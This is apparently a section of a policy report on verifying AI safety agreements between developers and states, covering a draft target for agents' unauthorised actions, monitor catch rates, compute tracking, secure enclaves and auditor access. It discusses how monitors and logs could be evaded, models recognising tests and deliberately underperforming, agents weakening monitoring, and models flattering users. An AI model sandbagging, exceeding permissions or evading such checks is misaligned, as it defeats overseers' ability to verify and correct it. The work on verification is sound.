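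Models' written reasoning seems to be becoming weaker evidence of whether an action was deliberate. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that make models possible to monitor and found many of them declining, some faster than AISI had expected. An agreement that relied on this reasoning might therefore become harder to verify with each generation of models. It is safer to define a breach by what an agent did, and to measure it in real work wherever possible, much as regulators started testing cars on the road.

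### Can the parties set a tolerable risk?

All four targets are proxies for what people care about, the chance of serious harm. Some other industries limit that chance directly. American and European regulators require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they take to mean less than about one in a billion per flight hour. They started from the historical rate of serious accidents, about one per million hours. About a tenth of those accidents, or one per ten million hours, came from faults in the aircraft's systems. The regulators assumed that a large aircraft has around 100 possible system failures that could cause such an accident, and dividing the rate equally among them gives one in a billion for each.

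Engineers calculate that figure from the measured failure rates of parts and the chance that all the backups fail together, because nobody could confirm it by counting crashes of a new aircraft. For AI, a stated risk is attractive because it makes the value judgment explicit and lets people compare very different dangers. A capability ceiling already implies some tolerable risk, so stating that risk seems more honest.

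The opposing view is that nobody can yet calculate a failure probability for AI. There is no list of parts with known failure rates, and copies of the same model share the same faults, so one copy is a poor backup for another. Aviation supports this objection. Its regulators have no accepted way to calculate a failure probability for software, so they don't ask for one. They use a process commitment instead, requiring a more demanding development process for software whose failure would be more serious.

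Public estimates for AI don't inspire much confidence either. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) repeats Amodei's 2025 statement that there is a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". If that is even roughly right, the risk is so far above what aviation tolerates that the comparison needs no precise calculation. But the estimate is a personal judgment. Another well-informed person could give a figure a hundred times smaller, and no one could show who was wrong.

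Anthropic's draft federal bill defines how severe a harm must be to justify blocking a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could ask a judge to block a model only if there was a foreseeable danger that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The summary gives no minimum probability, so a judge would have to decide how likely a harm must be to count as "foreseeable".

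The parties to an agreement can measure how often AI agents take unauthorised actions, but the chance that one of those actions ends in disaster is mostly a guess. The expected number of disasters depends on both. Suppose agents carry out a billion tasks a year and take one unauthorised action per 10,000 tasks, or 100,000 in total. If one in a million of those actions causes a disaster, the parties should expect one disaster every ten years. If one in 10,000 does, they should expect ten a year, a hundred times as many.

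The objection therefore seems strong enough to rule out using a probability of catastrophe to test for breach. A company that had to estimate its own risk would be tempted to understate it, as a bank is when it uses its own risk model. But the parties still have to choose limits, and a rough discussion of how much harm is tolerable is better than picking round numbers. They can debate probabilities when they set the limits, then check compliance against something they can count.

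### A draft target for unauthorised actions

The rate of unauthorised actions seems the best of the four candidates to try first. The parties can measure it in real work, where models less often identify the task as a test, and it does not depend on a benchmark that models could saturate. Developers can influence it through measures such as permissions and monitoring. A target based on this rate would do little about the risk of a rare catastrophe, for which a capability ceiling with strong protections is more suitable.

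The draft below separates the test for breach from incident reporting. The test uses only a random sample that an outside reviewer checks, so a developer would not come closer to a breach by finding and reporting more of its own incidents. A monitor screens the sample, and people confirm what it flags.

The threshold of 24 assumes that the monitor catches 80 per cent of violations and that violations are independent of each other. A developer exactly at the limit would have just under a 4 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm, and one at twice the limit would have a 94 per cent chance of being caught. If the monitor caught only 49 per cent of violations, as in AISI's simulation, the chance of catching the developer at twice the limit would fall to about 19 per cent, so the reviewer has to test the monitor every time.

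| Term | What the agreement would specify |
|---|---|
| Promise | The developer's agents take no more than 1 unauthorised action per 10,000 tasks |
| Numerator | Any action beyond what the user, the developer or the owner of a system has permitted, if it changes or copies data, spends money, contacts someone or weakens monitoring. It counts even if it does no harm |
| Denominator | Tasks by all agents that can reach systems outside a sealed test, including unreleased models that the company uses itself. Each 100 commands to other software, or part of 100, counts as one task |
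| Time window | Each half-year, from January to June and from July to December |
| Sample | 200,000 tasks that the reviewer picks at random after the half-year ends |
| Check on the monitor | The reviewer adds 200 known violations, which don't count towards the total. If the monitor finds fewer than 160, the developer must supply a better one and the reviewer repeats the screening |
| Finding of breach | 24 or more confirmed unauthorised actions in the sample |
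| Late discoveries | The count becomes final six months after the half-year ends |
| Incident reports | The developer reports any known intrusion into an outside system within 15 days of discovering it. Reports don't add to the count, but hiding an intrusion is a separate breach |
| Starting point | The first half-year only establishes each developer's current rate. The parties then confirm the limit or change it, and review it every year |

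## Checking AI targets between rivals

The draft target for unauthorised actions relies on an outside reviewer because the records of agents' tasks contain customers' files and trade secrets, which a developer won't hand to a competitor. The competitor has little reason to accept a number without the records behind it.

Suppose developer A tells developer B that its newest model took over a defended test network in only 1 of 12 runs. B needs evidence for four claims before it can rely on this result.

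| Claim | How A could cheat | Main checks | Can parties use them now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has declared all its relevant computing | Train a stronger model at a hidden site | Chip records, satellites, inspections, whistleblowers | Partly, because large sites are hard to hide |
| The declared work is what ran | Train a secret model on declared chips | Logs, re-running samples, network taps, power meters | Mostly not |
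| The tested model is the one A trained and uses | Submit a weaker model | File fingerprints, secure enclaves | In demonstrations |
| A reports the result truthfully | Publish only the best of many results | Secure enclaves, outside auditors | On a small scale |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in nearly the same way. B needs all four, because even a perfect test of A's declared model gives B no information about a model at a hidden site.

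### Finding all the computing

AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to find than software or data. A big data centre also needs distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. The estimate is based on one project, whose classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

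Whether small sites matter depends on the promise. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the usual formula for computing use:

operations = peak speed of a chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds × number of chips

An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If chips of this kind achieve 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 of them perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month. Four proposed agreements would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A site with 1,000 such chips, probably too small for satellites to pick out, could reach the lowest limit in a month but would need more than 80 years to reach the highest.

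These figures also assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out that a government is hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they expect 100,000 to be difficult to conceal.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking AI chips rather than searching for the buildings that house them. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three firms make the fast memory they need, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Existing chips are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace most of the others but leave about a million unaccounted for.

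Inspectors could start counting chips at declared sites almost immediately and install cameras to show that none were removed afterwards. A less intrusive method would have each chip reply to signals from servers around the world. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a signal, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because signals can't travel faster than light. But each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could reply from somewhere else.

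Many developers rent their chips, so cloud companies' billing records and allocation logs provide another check. But a customer could stay under a limit by splitting its work among several cloud companies, and the companies would have to share information to notice.

Technicians, builders and researchers may also report a hidden site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) expects whistleblowers to come forward, because governments would probably sign such an agreement only if many people were already worried about AI. That is plausible where speaking out is fairly safe, but much less so where whistleblowers could be imprisoned.

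### Checking what the chips did

Once B knows where A's chips are, it needs to know what A is running on them. The most developed idea for checking this is to re-run a sample of the work.

1. During training, A saves regular snapshots of its model and sends B a *hash* of each one. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the contents, but changing the file changes the hash.
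2. Later, B picks some of the intervals between snapshots at random.
3. A sends the code, the data and the snapshot from the start of each chosen interval to a data centre that both sides trust. The hash shows that A hasn't altered the snapshot.
4. The data centre repeats the work and checks whether it produces the next snapshot.

If A has falsified 20 of 1,000 intervals and B checks 100, B has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. The arithmetic is the same as for opening a sample of plutonium containers.

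This shows that the declared work is genuine, but not that A's chips did nothing else. B also has to add up how long the declared work should take and see whether enough chip time is left over for a violation. A could defeat this check by declaring a slow version of its program, running a faster one, and using the time saved for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues' list of open research questions includes estimating how fast a piece of work could run and detecting code and data designed to fool the re-run. The trusted data centre doesn't exist yet.

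Power readings alone are poor evidence that a data centre is doing no extra work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements of NVIDIA's older A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computing a power reading cannot rule out. In the worst case it was 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity, so the reading ruled out almost nothing. They also found a schedule of work that would hide at least 41 per cent. With the tightest restrictions, including re-running the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that still leaves room for the work of 5,900 chips, which at the speed assumed earlier would pass 10²⁴ operations in about five days.

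Another approach is to record the data travelling between chips or in and out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture this traffic without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. The design is schematic, so nobody knows yet how well it would withstand a determined cheat.

For some promises, limiting what chips can do may be simpler than finding out what they did. Training a large model across many chips requires moving far more data between them than answering users' questions does. Inspectors could therefore let chips communicate freely within groups of, for example, 128, but give each group only a slow connection to the outside. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing technology and no access to the developer's code. The method would suit a ban on large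 training runs, but it wouldn't show how the models behave.

### Making sure it is the same model

A could still submit a weak model for testing and sell a stronger one. In principle, hashes solve this too. The tester calculates a hash of the model's weights, and A has to prove that the service it sells is running weights with the same hash.

The usual way to prove this is with a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the owner can't read. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the enclave starts, it calculates hashes of the software it has loaded and signs them with that key, a process called *attestation*. Anyone with the manufacturer's public certificate can check that the signature came from a real chip and compare the hashes with those of the software they expected.

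*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working example. Before the service starts a model, it compares the weights and settings with hashes fixed in the attested software, and it won't start the model if they don't match.

The leading developers don't offer this to ordinary customers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such protection for running their models. Google sells enclaves to its cloud customers, but customers who use Gemini through its standard interface can't check an attestation. *From Models to Services* (2026) lists verifying a closed model's identity at the scale of a real service as an open problem.

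Rivals can't rely on the labels that companies attach to their models' answers to confirm which model produced them. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) found that requests for different models sometimes returned the same identifying code. It also warns that attestation fails if the company being checked controls the whole process.

Matching hashes of model weights would not reliably show whether a deployed system behaves like the one that was tested. Compressing a model to run it more cheaply changes its weights, and therefore its hash, even if its behaviour hardly changes. Two services with identical weights can also behave very differently if one has stronger filters or gives the model access to more tools. An agreement would have to list everything that affects behaviour and specify which changes require a new test.

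### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Even with the right model, A could report a false score, or a true but misleading one. One leading developer reportedly tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and published only the best result. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would typically have been about two standard deviations above their average by chance.

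Someone other than the developer could run the test instead, but the developer doesn't want to release the weights, and the tester doesn't want to reveal questions that the developer could use in training. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how an enclave can protect both the weights and the questions. Each side checks the attestation and approves the code. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, the tester sends in the encrypted questions, and the enclave releases only the agreed results. If part of the code is secret, the software can confirm that the hidden part uses only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

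OpenMined, a non-profit, first tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, using GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data. Its 2026 test with Google involved real secrets on both sides. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), another non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had seen, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test of harmful content with its own questions.

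This is the best evidence so far that a developer and a tester can get a result while keeping their secrets from each other. The tester still had to trust Google, though. The protection normally fails only if the cloud company and the chip maker conspire, but here Google was both the developer and the cloud company, and its own service checked the attestation. Some of Google's code also couldn't be inspected, because rewriting it would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but a competitor might not.

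The test used a small model on a single H100, while the largest models need many chips working together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enclaves as suitable for checks on one chip but not yet for whole training runs, although its information about NVIDIA's products may be out of date. The enclave added less than 5 per cent to the computing required, so speed doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review took more effort.

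### How soon could this work?

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) make four deliberately pessimistic assumptions in *Verification for International AI Governance*: developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss, better methods will quickly reduce the computing a dangerous model needs, armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover even that work. Under those conditions, they judge that states can't yet verify rules on data centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then.

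Under one proposal, hardware in each country's data centres would produce hashes of the work done there. A neutral data centre, built and guarded jointly by both sides, would then check the underlying data against the hashes and test whether the work followed the rules.

Baker and colleagues consider only very large projects, which use thousands of chips for months. They propose six layers of checks: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, should be able to verify compliance alone, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. The researchers expect that cheats could evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

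Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and an opponent with a government's resources. They say most of the methods need years of research, but that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, an inspector can stand next to the chips if nobody can build a tamper-proof monitor.

| Question | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
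| When could monitoring devices be ready for existing chips? | Under two years to design and test one type | No date, because technical problems remain unsolved | Perhaps several months of focused work |
| How useful are whistleblowers and interviews? | Likely to be effective | Nearly ready, but of uncertain effectiveness | A useful addition, but too unreliable to support an agreement alone |
| What about new security features inside chips? | They need better protection against tampering | They could eventually give the most precise evidence | They would take years, and rivals might never trust them |

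The timing estimates differ partly because they concern different devices. Harack and colleagues mean simple devices with one narrow purpose, and they admit that the difficulty, cost and time of installing them everywhere are unknown. Scher and Thiergart mean a more complicated device that could inspect a chip's memory. The 2026 gateway was still a schematic, which favours the longer estimate, though nobody has yet made the focused effort that Harack and colleagues describe.

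The disagreement about whistleblowers and interviews matters more, because they are among the few checks that parties could use soon. There is little evidence of how well they would work for AI. An agreement that relied on them alone would be risky, but they are cheap, and a party that is cheating can't easily test whether they are working.

All three reports conclude that verification is achievable with enough effort. Their shared conclusion is weaker evidence than it seems, because Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage each worked on two of the reports.

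In a March 2026 update, MIRI, where Scher and Thiergart wrote their report, noted a growing market for chips specialised in running models. These chips would probably be inefficient for the first stage of training, but a determined government might use them for training anyway, so inspectors couldn't safely ignore them. MIRI also said that AI is still advancing faster than testers' ability to measure it.

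### Following a rule or achieving a result

Most of these methods check whether the use of computing followed a rule. A limit on the size of a training run is an action commitment, because the developer decides how large the run will be. An outcome target, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised actions by a model, also requires a trustworthy measurement of what the model does.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even if states can prove that a model used fewer than a certain number of operations, or scored below a certain level on a test, someone still has to show that this makes the world safer. Scher and Thiergart add that many important properties of AI may remain impossible to verify even with perfect security, because the science of testing is immature. If a model recognises the test and deliberately does badly, its score will be misleading even though the enclave reports it accurately.

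Current tools can verify a few promises of each kind, but only the simpler ones.

| Promise | Kind | Can rivals check it now? |
|---|---|---|
| A declared data centre stays switched off | Action | Yes, if inspectors can stay on site |
| No training run exceeds 10²⁵ operations | Action | Not reliably, because of hidden work and hidden sites |
| A model scores below a limit on a secret test | Outcome | Between companies, for a small model, if the tester trusts the cloud company |
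| Agents take at most 1 unauthorised action per 10,000 real tasks | Outcome | Only through an auditor with access to the logs |

The same tools could together check the last promise. The developer would record every command its agents sent to other software and give its partners a hash of the log each day. At the end of the half-year, the partners would draw the random sample. An enclave would confirm that the sampled records matched the hashes, run an agreed monitor on them and release the number of suspected violations. An auditor bound to secrecy would still have to read the flagged cases, because people disagree about what counts as permission.

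This combination is untested, and its main weakness is that a hash can't show whether a log was complete when the developer made it. Suppose agents take 2 unauthorised actions per 10,000 tasks, twice the limit, and the developer leaves a tenth of the tasks out of the log, including half the unauthorised actions. The rate in the log would then be about 1.1 per 10,000. With the sample and threshold in the draft target, the chance of catching the developer would fall from 94 per cent to about 9 per cent.

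Outcome targets therefore also need accounts of computing use, to show that no tasks are missing rather than to limit computing. If the missing tasks used a tenth of a busy data centre's capacity, the most precise check that Kimpson and colleagues describe might reveal the gap, but power readings alone would not.

### What developers and governments have tried

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning attacks. Every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

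OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following their developers' instructions over a user's, but did less well than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of questions designed to make models invent facts. This avoided many errors but made them less useful.

Because each company ran its own tests, neither had to trust the other's results. Neither company's findings uniformly favored its own models. But both tested through an interface that any software developer can pay to use, so they couldn't confirm which weights they were testing. Each company also relaxed some of its filters for the tests, so the results didn't necessarily apply to products such as ChatGPT. Anthropic couldn't use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

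The exercise would not have worked as a test of whether a company had breached a limit. Both companies said they weren't aiming for exact comparisons, and Bowman and colleagues warned that the absolute values of their main scores were not meaningful because they depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting scenarios. To enforce a limit, the companies would have needed a shared set of scenarios and an agreed way to score them. OpenAI suggested that standard testing tools would make future exercises easier and that government institutes could help.

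In 2026 the two companies discussed making such tests a legal obligation. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported the talks in September. South Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* says the talks took place early in the year and that it is unclear whether the companies reached an agreement. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the companies as still negotiating.

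Under the reported terms, each company could test the other's commercial models but not keep the data. Both limits would make the deal less useful for verification. It would not have covered the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face breach, and a tester that had deleted its data would struggle to prove a disputed finding. Elon Musk has suggested that rivals review each other's models before release, which would cover unreleased models but expose more secrets.

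Governments can act as go-betweens. When AISI tested OpenAI's Astra models with their safeguards off, competitors learned the results without getting access to the models. They still had to trust AISI, and a published score doesn't prove that customers are using the version that was tested. Crowell & Moring report that in June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the US government to examine frontier models before release. Rivals can't learn much from it about a company that doesn't take part.

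### How much auditors may see

The companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. But without a common testing method, two auditors could reach different conclusions about identical models.

An auditor's access determines which claims it can check.

- With ordinary access, an auditor can ask a model questions and score the answers. It can't tell whether the company uses the same model elsewhere.
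- With access to weights, logs and training records, it can compare the tested model with the deployed one and look for missing tasks.
- With access like an employee's, it can also talk to staff, read internal messages and notice work that never reached the official records.

Developers have generally given outside evaluators only the first kind. Amodei proposed evaluators with "employee-like access", and International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* quotes Sam Altman as promising the same at OpenAI. Granting this access would help more than any other step companies could take next year, since it needs no new technology. It would also give auditors the kind of access Eurostat lacked in Greece.

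An auditor can have access to a company's AI systems and still not be independent of the company. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between evaluators and AI companies, with potential conflicts of interest and no uniform rules. A company that chooses its auditor and decides what the auditor may see can replace one that is too critical. Competitors could reduce this problem by paying auditors from a common fund and assigning them by lot. They would also have to let auditors tell the other signatories whether a company met its target, even if everything else stays secret.

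### Between companies, and between the United States and China

Checks are much easier between companies in one country than between hostile governments. American developers can sue one another over broken contracts, and their government could punish false statements or order an inspection. A developer would struggle to build a large data centre without leaving traces in its accounts, its electricity bills and chip makers' sales records. One auditor can also work for several developers under the same confidentiality rules.

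The available technology is probably good enough for checking AI targets between rivals. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers existing enclaves adequate for commercial models. A competitor could try to break into one, but it would take a serious legal risk for information that might soon be out of date.

Harack would not rely on the same enclaves to protect state secrets, because their designers didn't build them to withstand attacks by the United States or China. The signature that proves an enclave is genuine also depends on the chip's manufacturer. China would have to trust American companies such as NVIDIA and Intel, or the United States would have to trust Huawei. Neither country could easily rule out a hidden back door, since examining the whole structure of an advanced chip destroys it.

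Each government could also help its own companies cheat by hiding a data centre, telling a domestic auditor to lie, or punishing whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Confirming this may be harder than solving any of the technical problems they do examine.

The two countries would therefore need more evidence from their own satellites and intelligence, and more equipment they had built or inspected together. They would also have to agree which country would host the neutral data centre and what would happen to the secrets inside if one side left the agreement. Military computing would be the hardest to check. Something like the covers that hid warheads under New START could protect secrets during inspections, but a country might still refuse to admit inspectors to a site where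 its armed forces use AI.

A limit on unauthorised actions is a reasonable goal for American developers within a year or two, if they give auditors enough access. The United States and China would do better to start with promises about things inspectors can count, such as the number of chips at declared sites. Checking those promises would let both countries practise the inspections that a more ambitious agreement would need.
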